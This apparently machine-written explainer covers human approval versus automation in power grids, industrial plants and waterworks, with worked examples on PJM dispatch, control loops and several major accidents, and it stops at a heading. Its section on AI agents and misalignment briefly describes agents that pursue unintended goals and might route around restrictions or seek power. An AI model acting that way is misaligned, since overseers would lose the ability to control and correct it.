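# How much human approval remains in automated critical infrastructure

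## What does it mean for a decision to run without human approval?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society can hardly do without, such as electricity, water, transport and payments. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union's definition, which covers the physical and virtual assets on which health, safety, security or economic and social well-being depends. Machines make a large share of the day-to-day decisions in these systems. Controllers open valves, relays disconnect faulty power lines and bank computers accept card payments, usually before anyone has looked at the individual case. Much of this automation is decades old and involves no AI in the current sense. How much human approval remains in it depends partly on what counts as approval, which is hard to settle even for a household thermostat.

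Someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in October. Over the winter, the thermostat switches the boiler on and off thousands of times, and nobody approves each switch. Sign-off is a person's approval of one specific action before it takes effect. Advance approval is a person's approval of a rule, limit or setting under which a machine then acts many times without further approval. The thermostat's switching has advance approval, because it follows from the temperature a person chose, but no sign-off.

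An office door can involve both automated decisions and human ones. NIST, the US standards institute, describes such a door in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial and building control systems. A badge reader sends a badge's details to a controller, a server checks them against a list of access rights, and the lock opens or stays shut. Nobody approves each entry, although a manager approved the list. If someone forces the door, an alarm goes to a person, who decides whether to send a guard.

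Advance approval takes little effort because one decision covers thousands of actions. It also covers circumstances that nobody considered when making the decision. A thermostat, for example, will heat an empty house for two weeks if the family forgets to turn it down.

### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen, who work on automation and safety at the Arctic University of Norway, distinguish four ways of placing a person in relation to an automated system and suggest uses for each.

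| Mode | The person's part | If the person does nothing | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in the individual decision; the machine stays within preset safety limits | The action goes ahead | Balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | The action goes ahead | Steady running; forecasting which equipment needs repair |
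| Human in the loop | Approves the action beforehand | The action does not happen | Restoring or rearranging a service |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for calling in a person | The machine carries on within the limits already in force | Crises and disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen treat the distinction between a person on the loop and a person in the loop as crucial. A person on the loop can override the machine, while a person in the loop has to approve the action as part of the decision. Both arrangements may have the same operator at the same screen, but if that operator is busy, asleep or unsure, the action happens anyway with a person on the loop and waits with a person in the loop.

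Two American researchers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, made much the same distinction in 1978. A presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, reproduces their scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer acts once a person has approved the action. At level 6, it acts unless a person steps in within a time limit, and at level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

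If a controller acts within 50 milliseconds of a measurement, even a supervisor with full authority to stop the controller cannot prevent that action, because it is over before anyone could read the screen. The supervisor can only stop later actions. A system that officially has a human on the loop can therefore make its fastest decisions with the human out of the loop. Requiring approval also has a weakness, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

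Human in command does not fit neatly with the other three modes. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve it mainly for emergencies in which the trade-offs are political or ethical. But an engineer who sets a pressure limit on an ordinary working day does the same kind of thing on a smaller scale, and this is advance approval. A function can therefore be out of the loop and under human command at once, because a person chose the limits even though no one watches the individual decisions. The paper allows for such mixtures by treating the modes as ideal types, several of which may operate together in one facility or alternate as conditions change.

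Sharma and Pursiainen read the EU's AI Act of 2024 as classing AI safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water and road traffic as high-risk. Designers of these components must make it possible for people to oversee them. The Act does not forbid fully automated operation, and requiring that people be able to oversee a system is weaker than requiring them to approve each action.

### The machinery

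The computers and networks that control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. NIST uses the term for building automation and transport systems as well as industrial plant.

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call this closed-loop control when no person intervenes between the measurement and the correction. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the result, like a garden sprinkler on a timer that runs even when it rains. In manual mode, people control the equipment themselves. According to NIST, control loops have cycle times ranging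 from milliseconds to minutes, and speed and regularity are reasons to automate them because people may be unable to keep up reliably.

In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or switches in a fast, fixed cycle. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines or power lines, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software collects readings, displays them to operators in a control centre and sends commands back to the equipment. Some of those commands come from operators and some from the software itself.

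Operators in a control centre see periodic samples of what the equipment is doing. In NIST's example, the centre collects readings every 5 or 60 seconds, and alarms arrive in between. A PLC with a 50-millisecond cycle completes 100 cycles between readings taken five seconds apart. Many field devices can act on their own programming without an instruction from the centre.

A setpoint does not always come from a person. Engineers often nest control loops so that the output of a slower loop becomes the setpoint of a faster one. Somebody approved this arrangement, but the faster loop may be using a setpoint that no person has ever seen.

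The Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s, is a common way to sort a company's machines into levels. The version below follows joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and agencies from five other countries.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs |
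| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | SCADA, operators' screens |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Production management software, archives of past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office IT, company-wide data analysis |

Closed-loop control happens mostly at Purdue levels 0 and 1, and operators work mainly from level 2 upwards. For security, NIST recommends firewalls that let only neighbouring levels communicate, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot send anything directly to a PLC, but it concedes that business needs often force some connection between the office and the plant. The Purdue levels are little help in describing payment systems and securities markets, which have no valves or motors to control and run almost entirely on ordinary IT. The difference between sign-off and advance approval applies equally to those systems.

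### AI agents and misalignment

Most PLCs follow fixed rules, often written in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a wiring diagram. The same inputs in the same state give the same outputs, so whoever approves the program has, in principle, approved everything the controller will do. Large programs can still surprise the people who wrote them, but another engineer can read the rules and trace what went wrong.

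A machine learning model learns its rule from data rather than having an engineer write it, and the reasons for a given output may be hard to recover. One such model estimates when a pump will fail, and a person or another system acts on that prediction.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Such an agent might create files, take actions on the web or hand tasks to other agents. If its job were to cut a factory's energy bill, it could read the maintenance records, write a program to analyse them and then propose new setpoints, or enter them itself if it had access. Nobody would have set the order of these steps beforehand.

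A person approves in advance the rule that a programmable logic controller (PLC) will follow, but for an AI agent they approve a goal and a set of permissions, and the agent later works out how to act. Two runs from the same starting point may differ because developers usually build some randomness into the language models behind many agents. CISA and ASD's ACSC point this out in their guidance and also advise owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop.

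An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Definitions vary, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies a common element: goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. The paper describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, which also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When it was placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and in new surroundings it cut them down so fast that it destroyed the forest.

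Neither agent was broken, which distinguishes misalignment from an ordinary fault. A thermostat with a bad sensor may overheat a house all night, but cutting the power to the boiler stops the heating. A misaligned agent that can plan might treat such a restriction as an obstacle and look for another route to the same end, depending on its goals and abilities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that inferring from misalignment that humanity would lose power requires a much stronger notion of misalignment, such as agents that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people.

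### Six questions for any automated function

A brief search found no official inventory of the infrastructure decisions that run without human approval, though one may exist. Sharma and Pursiainen match sectors to oversight modes, but they recommend modes rather than survey what operators use, and their sector examples are mostly robots and autonomous vehicles. The alternative is to ask the same questions about each function.

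1. What triggers it? The trigger may be a measurement, a clock, a message from another machine or a person's command.
2. How fast does it act? The answer decides whether anyone could use an override in time.
3. What does the person do? People may sign off on each action, watch, set the rule in advance, or some mixture of these.
4. What bounds it? Some limits are lines of software, and others are physical, such as the width of a pipe. Hazardous plants often add a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that shuts the process down when it leaves safe limits.
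5. Can anyone undo it? A wrong temperature is easier to put right than an explosion.
6. Who can change its settings? This includes other machines, and anyone who gets hold of an engineer's access.

Temperature control in an office building, another of NIST's examples, is among the simplest of these functions. Sensors send temperature and humidity readings to a building controller. When a reading falls outside the setpoints, the controller signals a box in the ductwork to let through more or less air. The signal takes seconds at most, but conditions in the room may take many minutes to change.

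No person approves the controller's commands. Building staff may get an alert when a device fails or a reading looks wrong, so they are on the loop during the day, but out of it at night if nobody is at the screen. Setpoints and its program limit what the controller can do, and the size of the fans and ducts limits how much air a mistaken command can move.

Whether a heating or cooling error can be undone depends on what is in the room. An overheated office can be cooled within hours, but overheating a server room can ruin the equipment. In NIST's server room example, a sensor detects the heat, and control-centre staff, rather than an automated system, switch on an auxiliary air conditioner.

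Operators and engineers are officially in charge of the settings and can change setpoints and control algorithms from their screens, but so can anyone with their passwords. NIST notes that people at OT sites may share credentials, in which case the records may not show who made a change. A supervisory program may also be able to send the controller new targets. Once a setpoint changes, the controller bases every later adjustment on the new value, without human approval for each one.

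## Which decisions on a power grid run without an operator's sign-off?

Grids store little electricity, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. When they produce too little, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America or 50 in Europe. When they produce too much, the frequency rises. Machines make all the corrections that have to come within a fraction of a second. Operators sign off mainly on decisions that take minutes or longer, and some of those are now made without their approval too.

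| Function | How quickly it acts | The operator's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Often under a tenth of a second | None at the time; engineers choose the settings |
| Automatic disconnection of customers | Under a second once frequency crosses a threshold | None at the time; engineers choose the thresholds |
| Remedial action schemes | Under a second to several seconds | Sometimes switches the scheme on beforehand |
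| Automatic generation control | A new signal every few seconds | Watches and can adjust |
| Economic dispatch | Every five minutes | Approves each solution at some operators, watches at others |
| Starting and stopping power plants | A quarter of an hour to several days | Varies |
| Switching, ordered load shedding, restoration | Minutes to hours | Decides |

### Protection within seconds

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line, transformer or generator. If the readings match the pattern of a fault, such as a tree touching a line, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open and cut off the equipment. Engineers worked out the relay's settings beforehand, perhaps years earlier, and the operator learns of the event from an alarm. On many lines, the breaker also closes again automatically after a pause, in case the fault has cleared, and locks open only after several failed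 attempts.

Power plants make fast corrections to grid frequency on their own. A governor, a controller on a generator, raises output when frequency falls and lowers it when frequency rises. PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity market in a large part of the eastern United States, describes this response in its manual on balancing operations as automatic, independent of any central system and under way within seconds (PJM, 2026). PJM does not approve the governors' actions, but it checks them afterwards. Its engineers aim to pick two or three frequency disturbances a month and compare each generator's response with the expected response. A generator passes if it averages at least half the expected amount.

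If frequency keeps falling, relays at substations disconnect customers in blocks. They typically disconnect the first block at 59.5 hertz in the eastern United States and at 49 hertz in continental Europe. In Britain on 9 August 2019, relays cut off about a million customers when frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, after a lightning strike and the loss of two large generators. The local network companies had assigned those customers' circuits to the first block long before that day.

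Remedial action schemes deal with more specific dangers. Engineers identify an event that the grid could not withstand, such as the loss of two lines carrying power out of a region with many power plants, and program a response, such as immediately disconnecting some of those plants. A scheme does not protect against events its designers did not foresee. Operators have to arm, or switch on, some schemes when power flows are high enough to make them necessary. Arming is a narrow form of advance approval, because the operator agrees to one action if one particular event occurs.

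### Automatic generation control

Governors halt a change in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz. A program at the grid operator's control centre, called automatic generation control, does that. PJM's version runs every two seconds. It calculates the area control error (ACE), a measure in megawatts of how far the operator's area is from meeting its obligations to the wider grid:

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ) − Iₘₑ

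NIₐ is the actual net flow of power to neighbouring areas and NIₛ is the scheduled flow, with exports counted as positive. Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency. B, the frequency bias, is the area's expected contribution in megawatts for each 0.1 hertz of deviation, entered as a negative number. The factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. Iₘₑ corrects for known meter errors.

A figure for B appears in DeVita (2020), in *Enhancements to PJM Dispatch and Pricing*, a filing to the US energy regulator FERC. Rebecca Carroll, then PJM's director of dispatch, stated in an attached affidavit that PJM had to maintain a bias of 1,382.2 megawatts per 0.1 hertz. Suppose PJM should be exporting 2,000 megawatts but is exporting only 1,700, and frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. With no meter error, the sum is:

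ACE = (1,700 − 2,000) − 10 × (−1,382.2) × (59.98 − 60.00) = −300 − 276 = −576 megawatts

PJM is therefore 576 megawatts short. It owes its neighbours 300 megawatts, and another 276 is its share of the effort to restore frequency.

The frequency term also keeps the program from counteracting the governors. If a plant fails outside PJM and frequency drops to 59.98 hertz, governors inside PJM raise output, which pushes exports above schedule. If exports rise 276 megawatts above schedule, the two terms cancel and the ACE is zero. Without the frequency term, the program would count the extra exports as an error and signal PJM's plants to reduce output.

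PJM smooths the ACE into a regulation signal and sends it every two seconds to the owners of plants that have sold this service, who pass it on to the machines. That makes 43,200 signals a day, and no one approves them individually. Dispatchers are on the loop and can change the control mode, add a manual correction to the ACE or alter the scheduled frequency. When clocks that keep time by the grid have drifted by 10 seconds, a dispatcher sets the scheduled frequency to 59.98 or 60.02 hertz, and the automatic signals follow it until someone changes it back.

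PJM's regulation signal makes small, constant corrections without an operator's sign-off, but it can move only the capacity that plant owners have set aside for it. That may not be enough after the sudden loss of a big power plant, and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, gives PJM 15 minutes to recover. A dispatcher then decides whether to call on reserves, which is one of the largest corrections. To do so, the dispatcher selects the affected zone on a screen and broadcasts a request for a percentage of the reserves, typically all of them.

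### PJM's five-minute dispatch

Every five minutes PJM also calculates how much each running plant should produce. This calculation, called economic dispatch, minimizes the cost of meeting forecast demand without overloading power lines. The program that runs it starts automatically or on a dispatcher's command, and calculates output for a time eight to ten minutes ahead. It uses the plants' offers, a recent estimate of flows on the grid, and forecasts of demand and wind. Dispatchers also enter several possible corrections to the demand forecast, in megawatts, and the program produces a solution for each.

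In 2020, according to DeVita, dispatchers approved by hand every solution that PJM sent out. This put a human in the loop, on a very short cycle. Shah (2024), in *EMS*, a presentation to a PJM task force, gave approximate timings for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Computer solves the case | 1.5 minutes |
| Results appear on the dispatcher's screen | 20–30 seconds |
| Dispatcher reviews them | 2–2.5 minutes |
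| Dispatcher approves | 3 seconds |
| Instructions go out to plants | 10 seconds |

Shah (2024), in *Education*, put the review at about two minutes, which is too short for anyone to check the proposed output of every power plant. Carroll described dispatchers making a broader judgement about how well plants are following instructions, how closely demand matches the forecast and whether power lines are within their limits. If something looks wrong, they can refresh the inputs and run the program again.

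Some of the program's errors need a person to correct them. In one of Shah's examples, a solar farm is producing 50 megawatts, but its owner's offer still gives a maximum of 100. The program uses the missing 50 megawatts to relieve an overloaded line in its calculations, so its results show the problem as solved. The line stays overloaded, and a dispatcher has to order another plant to change its output. Missing data can also cause errors. If an owner does not submit a figure for how fast a plant can change output, the program uses 9,999 megawatts per minute.

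If dispatchers don't approve a new solution, plants keep following the last approved instructions while demand changes, and automatic generation control has to cover the difference. PJM therefore considered letting the software approve a solution by itself if no dispatcher had done so by a deadline. Under the plan, which Baizman and D'Antonio (2020) presented to market participants in *Recap and Dispatch Methodology*, the software would choose the same scenario as the last approved solution, and dispatchers could turn the feature off if they saw bad data or a threat to reliability. This would have moved PJM's dispatch from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because a solution could have taken effect without a dispatcher's approval.

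Carroll was wary of the plan. She pointed to a 2016 failure at another grid operator, when market software sent invalid instructions to power plants and dispatchers could not override them. The operator's area control error reached −3,227 megawatts and frequency fell to 59.83 hertz. Carroll concluded that more automation increases the risk that dispatchers lose track of what is happening, and that they need a way to intervene by hand. The 2016 case is stronger evidence for the need for manual intervention. A dispatcher with two minutes to review the invalid instructions might or might not have stopped them, but a working override would have allowed a correction either way.

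PJM introduced a new five-minute dispatch method in November 2021, but its later descriptions of the program don't mention the automatic approval. A market manual effective October 2025 states that cases run automatically and that generators should follow the signals once a solution is approved (PJM, 2025). It also allows for intervals with no approved solution, for example after a software failure. In the balancing manual revised for May 2026, dispatchers still select the best solution from those on their screens. *Manual 12, Balancing Operations* (Dropkin, 2026) presents a further revision, for 1 December 2026, that adapts the rules to separate products for raising and lowering output. Dispatchers therefore appear to have kept their sign-off into 2026, though the manuals cannot show how often they reject the program's solutions.

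Other grid operators require different amounts of human approval. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, also computes a dispatch about every five minutes, but its instructions normally go out without a dispatcher approving each solution. Dispatchers monitor the results and can override them. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator introduced bulk dispatch around the start of 2024. Software proposes instructions for many batteries and small plants, and a control engineer can approve and send them all as a single batch. Before this, engineers had often passed over small batteries because instructing them one at a time took too long.

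### Starting power plants

Dispatch adjusts the output of plants that are already running. A person or software must first decide which plants to start, a step engineers call commitment. Some plants need more than a day's notice.

PJM makes most of these choices through a day-ahead market. Owners submit offers, software selects the cheapest workable set, and PJM publishes the results by 13:30. It then aims for three more runs during the day, at 9:00, 14:15 and 18:00, timed so that gas plant owners can order fuel before the pipelines' deadlines. Another program looks up to two hours ahead. In the market manual, its results are "recommendations" for power plants but "decisions" for customers who have offered to cut their consumption for a price.

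People have more influence when the forecast is bad. Since Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM has scheduled some plants before the day-ahead market opens if it expects an emergency (D'Antonio 2026). New York leaves more to software at short notice. Under *Real-Time Markets and Schedules*, part of the tariff of the state's grid operator, NYISO, a program makes binding decisions to start and stop plants for periods that begin 15 or 30 minutes after it posts its results. Decisions to start or stop a plant are made far enough ahead for operators to approve them, but under the New York rules operators do not always do so.

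### Batteries and virtual power plants

A battery can switch from charging to discharging almost instantly, and its owner earns money by timing the switch well. Because prices may change every five minutes, many owners use software to forecast them and submit bids. Tesla's Autobidder, which has managed the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia, is one such program. The owner approves a strategy and limits on risk or wear, and the software decides what to bid.

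Owners of batteries in PJM's optional storage scheme make their own commitment decisions. For each hour, they declare whether the battery will charge, discharge, do either or be unavailable, and they can change the declaration until 65 minutes before the hour. PJM then dispatches the battery within its declared limits. A dispatcher may thus sign off on an instruction to a battery even though no person chose the bid that led to it.

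A virtual power plant combines many small devices, such as home batteries, thermostats and car chargers, under one company's control. Households approve this when they enrol, and the company can then send a command to thousands of devices at once, though some schemes let customers opt out of an event. In a test on 29 July 2025, California companies called on more than 100,000 home batteries, and no operator at the grid's control centre signed off on what each one did. The batteries supplied an average of about 535 megawatts for two hours, according to an analysis by the consultancy Brattle. That is roughly the output of a medium-sized gas plant.

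The person who sends such a command may approve a total for the whole fleet and let the software divide it among the devices. Device limits still apply, including battery size and any reserve the household has chosen to keep. However, anyone who controls the company's software can control far more equipment than a single home contains.

### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Large customers can also upset the balance between supply and demand without the grid operator's approval. Power Magazine reported that a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024. Relays cut off the line. Automatic reclosing re-energized it repeatedly while the fault was still there, causing another dip in voltage nearby each time. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, this produced six faults in 82 seconds.

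Data centres in the area had their own protection systems. During a brief voltage dip, a centre's equipment switches to batteries and then returns to the grid. But some systems count the dips, and after three within a minute they move the centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC (2025) called this logic "3 strikes you're out". About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, which the operators had not anticipated. Frequency and voltage rose, and to lower the voltage, operators switched off equipment that was supporting it.

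The relays, the reclosing and the data centres' protection all followed rules that different people had approved in advance for different purposes. The data centres' owners wanted to protect their computers, and the grid's planners had not allowed for so many centres disconnecting at once. NS Energy, citing NERC's findings, reported that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants rather than large customers.

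It happened again on 17 February 2025, when PJM lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand in the same part of Virginia. PJM had its largest such event so far on 22 July 2026, which Power Magazine put at 3 gigawatts. PJM's control centre ordered generation down, as the American Public Power Association reported, and brought its area control error (ACE) back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows. In PJM's account of the event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" and argued that they were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

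NERC issued a Level 3 alert on 4 May 2026. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. These include obtaining the settings that make a data centre disconnect and reconnect, studying the simultaneous loss of several centres, and testing new centres before connecting them fully. Control rooms should also be able to send instructions to the centres by voice or through SCADA.

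The last of these measures would help in a slow emergency but probably not in a repeat of July 2024. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) raises concerns about load reductions and power swings that happen within seconds and leave little or no time for a real-time response. Changing the protection settings beforehand addresses that problem more directly. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report back by 3 August, but did not have to carry out the actions. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026 and that they could take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them.

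### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. Operators had been dealing with unstable conditions for about half an hour, but the final collapse took less than half a minute, according to an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators.

| Local time in Spain | What happened | Manual or automatic |
|---|---|---|
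| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators reduced exports to France and connected more lines to steady the grid | Manual response |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Voltage rose, and some smaller wind and solar generators disconnected | Mostly automatic |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, removing about 355 megawatts of generation | Automatic |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected, removing more than 1,600 megawatts | Automatic |
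| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Frequency fell, and relays disconnected customers | Automatic |
| 12:33:21 | Relays opened the alternating-current lines to France | Automatic |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed | No one ordered it |

The operators reduced the swings by cutting exports and connecting more lines, but both steps lightened the load on each line, which tends to raise the voltage. Spanish operators could lower the voltage with reactors, large coils that counteract this effect, but had to switch them by hand. Many wind and solar plants ran under rules that did not have them adjust to the voltage minute by minute. The grid operator also asked for another gas plant in the south to start, according to the Spanish government's inquiry, but the plant would have needed more than an hour.

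Once voltage was too high, generators disconnected to avoid damage. Each disconnection reduced the power flowing through the lines and removed some of the equipment that had been holding voltage down, so voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The automatic disconnection of customers could not stop this. It responds to low frequency, which cutting demand helps correct, but cutting demand also reduces the power flowing through the lines, which raises voltage.

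Operators had 27 seconds between the transformer's disconnection and the collapse. Requiring them to approve each relay's action would not have saved the grid, because a generator left connected at excessive voltage may be damaged. Earlier action had a better chance of preventing the collapse. Faster automatic control might have limited the voltage rise, as might a decision that morning to run more plants in the south. The blackout suggests that slow manual control and fast automatic protection were poorly coordinated, but not that either should simply replace the other.

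### What operators still decide

Operators decide on most planned switching. When a company wants to take a line out of service for repairs, people study the effect, agree on a time and carry out the steps in order, often from a control centre through SCADA. California's grid operator has tried an AI assistant for reading reports on such outages, a task that doesn't involve operating breakers. Intruders who gain access to the controls can also switch equipment remotely, as they did in 2015 when they used operators' own systems to cut power in parts of Ukraine.

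Operators also decide when to cut off customers before the automatic relays do. PJM's tariff, in the version that DeVita filed, sets out a sequence of warnings, followed by a "manual load dump" if PJM's dispatchers decide it is necessary. PJM then directs local companies to disconnect customers. This gives people some control over who loses power and for how long, provided they can see the shortage coming. In the 2003 blackout in North America, failed alarms kept operators in Ohio from seeing how serious their situation was.

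Even when operators decide whether to cut power to customers, automatic relay settings may limit how long they have to decide. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, power plants in Texas were failing in extreme cold, and the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, relays could have disconnected more plants and perhaps brought down the whole Texas grid. ERCOT's operators ordered enough customers disconnected to bring the frequency back up in time.

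Operators have the most room for judgement when restoring power. After a total blackout, they begin with plants that can start without outside power, or with a line from a neighbouring grid that still has power. They restore power to the network one section at a time and reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once could cause another collapse. On 28 April 2025, the first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the blackout. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back shortly after midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning.

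## Which decisions in industrial plants and waterworks run without an operator's sign-off?

Refineries, chemical plants and waterworks divide decisions between people and machines in much the same way as power grids. Controllers make small corrections all day, and operators step in when a plant starts up, changes product or leaves its normal range. Many plant processes are slower than a grid because tanks can store material, whereas power lines can't store electricity. An operator may have an hour to notice that a tank is filling too fast. Owners usually don't rely on operators to notice mistakes that could cause an explosion or a toxic release.

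### Layers of control

A small waterworks may run on a few PLCs. A refinery more often uses a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers around the site that share one set of operators' screens. Either way, the controllers typically recalculate their corrections about once a second or faster.

Many large plants add advanced process control (APC), software that shifts the setpoints every minute or so towards higher output or lower energy use, within limits that engineers have entered. It uses a model of the process to predict how temperatures, pressures and flows will respond to a change. A waterworks may have a simpler version that raises the target level in its tanks overnight, when electricity for pumping is cheap. Operators can switch this software off and choose the setpoints themselves.

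When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts the operator, who has to find the cause and respond. If the operator doesn't respond in time, or the response fails, a safety instrumented system closes valves or stops machines by itself. It has its own sensors and controller, so one fault is less likely to disable both the ordinary controls and the shutdown.

### One loop in numbers

Suppose a waterworks keeps treated water in a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres, so each centimetre of depth holds one cubic metre. The target level is 3 metres. Customers draw 200 cubic metres an hour. The inlet valve admits 400 cubic metres an hour when fully open and is half open, so inflow matches demand and the level is steady until demand rises to 240.

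The valve follows a proportional-integral controller, the most common kind in industry:

valve opening (%) = 50 + e + ∫e dt

Here e is how many centimetres the level is below target, and time is in hours. The 50 is the valve's starting position. The proportional term, e, adds one percentage point for each centimetre of error. The integral term adds up the error over time, so a level that stays 5 centimetres low for two hours adds 10 points. An engineer chose the weight of each term, 1 for both in this example.

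| Time after demand rises | Level below target (cm) | Proportional term | Integral term | Valve opening | Inflow (m³ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 57.0% | 228 |
| 30 minutes | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 60.0% | 240 |
| 1 hour | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 61.4% | 245 |
| 2 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 60.5% | 242 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60% | 240 |

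The proportional term responds immediately, but on its own it could hold the valve at 60% only if the level stayed 10 centimetres off target. The integral term keeps growing until it supplies the needed 10 percentage points of valve opening and the level returns to 3 metres. A controller that updates every second calculates the valve's position 10,800 times in the first three hours, without anyone approving the results.

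An operator could have changed the target at any point, or switched the loop to manual and positioned the valve, and an engineer could have changed the weights. Neither needed to intervene as long as the level sensor was working.

Now suppose that demand is back at 200, the valve is half open, and the sensor sticks at 2.9 metres. The controller calculates a constant error of 10 centimetres, so it opens the valve to 60% immediately and by another 10 points every hour. After t hours the tank has gained 40t + 20t² cubic metres, so the water reaches 3.8 metres after about 74 minutes and the rim, at 4 metres, after about 87. The screen still shows 2.9 metres, and an alarm set at 3.5 metres won't sound if it uses the same sensor. An attentive operator might wonder why the valve keeps opening while the displayed level doesn't move, but a separate switch at 3.8 metres that closes the inlet is more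 likely to prevent an overflow.

On 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank, so the alarms that depended on the gauge gave no warning. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it also failed. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

### Safety instrumented systems

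Engineers rate an automatic safety function by how often it may fail when needed. A function at safety integrity level 2, the second of four levels in the international standard, may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. If gauge faults would otherwise overflow a tank once every 10 years, a level 2 shut-off would reduce that to between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, assuming that the gauge and the shut-off fail independently and that someone maintains both. At the Buncefield depot, the shut-off switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but staff had not understood the padlock's purpose.

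Needless shutdowns are expensive, so designers of important functions often install three sensors and have the system shut down the process when any two indicate a problem. One faulty sensor then can't cause a shutdown or prevent a necessary one. After a shutdown, the system usually holds the equipment in its safe state until a person resets it, so in many plants it can stop the process without sign-off but can't restart it.

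Automatic shutdown works well where stopping is safe. Cutting off petrol to a tank does little harm, but cutting off a town's water leaves hospitals and fire hydrants without supply, and low pressure can draw dirt into the pipes. Waterworks designers have to decide which failures justify an automatic stop and which should only call an operator. Safety systems are also computers, so intruders can reprogram them. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders tampered with one at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

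### What operators still decide

Start-up is the hardest routine job to automate fully, because levels, flows and temperatures are far from the values the controllers were tuned for. Operators often switch control loops to manual and open valves step by step. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were refilling a distillation tower after maintenance. The procedure called for automatic level control, but they kept the tower's outlet valve closed manually for about three hours while liquid flowed in. They had full control of the valve but did not know how much liquid was in the tower, because the level gauge gave a false reading and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed into a vent system, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

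People also decide when to change product. At a refinery, for example, they choose which crude oil to switch to and when, and software may then carry out much of the sequence. Responding to alarms takes more judgement. A low tank level could mean a burst main, a failed pump or a bad sensor, and each needs a different response. Operators can cope with a few alarms an hour but not with the hundreds that a serious fault may set off within minutes.

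Bypassing a safety function normally takes explicit approval. A technician who tests one of three pressure sensors has to bypass it so that the system doesn't treat the test as a real reading, and in a well-run plant a supervisor signs a time-limited permit for this. With one sensor out of service, the system can tolerate fewer faults until the technician finishes. Changes to controller logic are supposed to go through a similar process, in which one engineer writes the change, another reviews it, and someone tests it before loading it. Some sites follow these steps much more carefully than others.

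Waterworks operators set chemical doses, switch between water sources and take samples by hand. The dosing itself is usually automatic, with chlorine pumps that speed up as flow increases. Many small works have nobody on site at night, only an operator on call. More human involvement does not always make the water safer. In May 2000, contaminated water from a municipal well in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. The well's operators were supposed to measure chlorine every day but often recorded made-up figures instead. A public inquiry concluded that continuous monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak.

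### Controllers that learn

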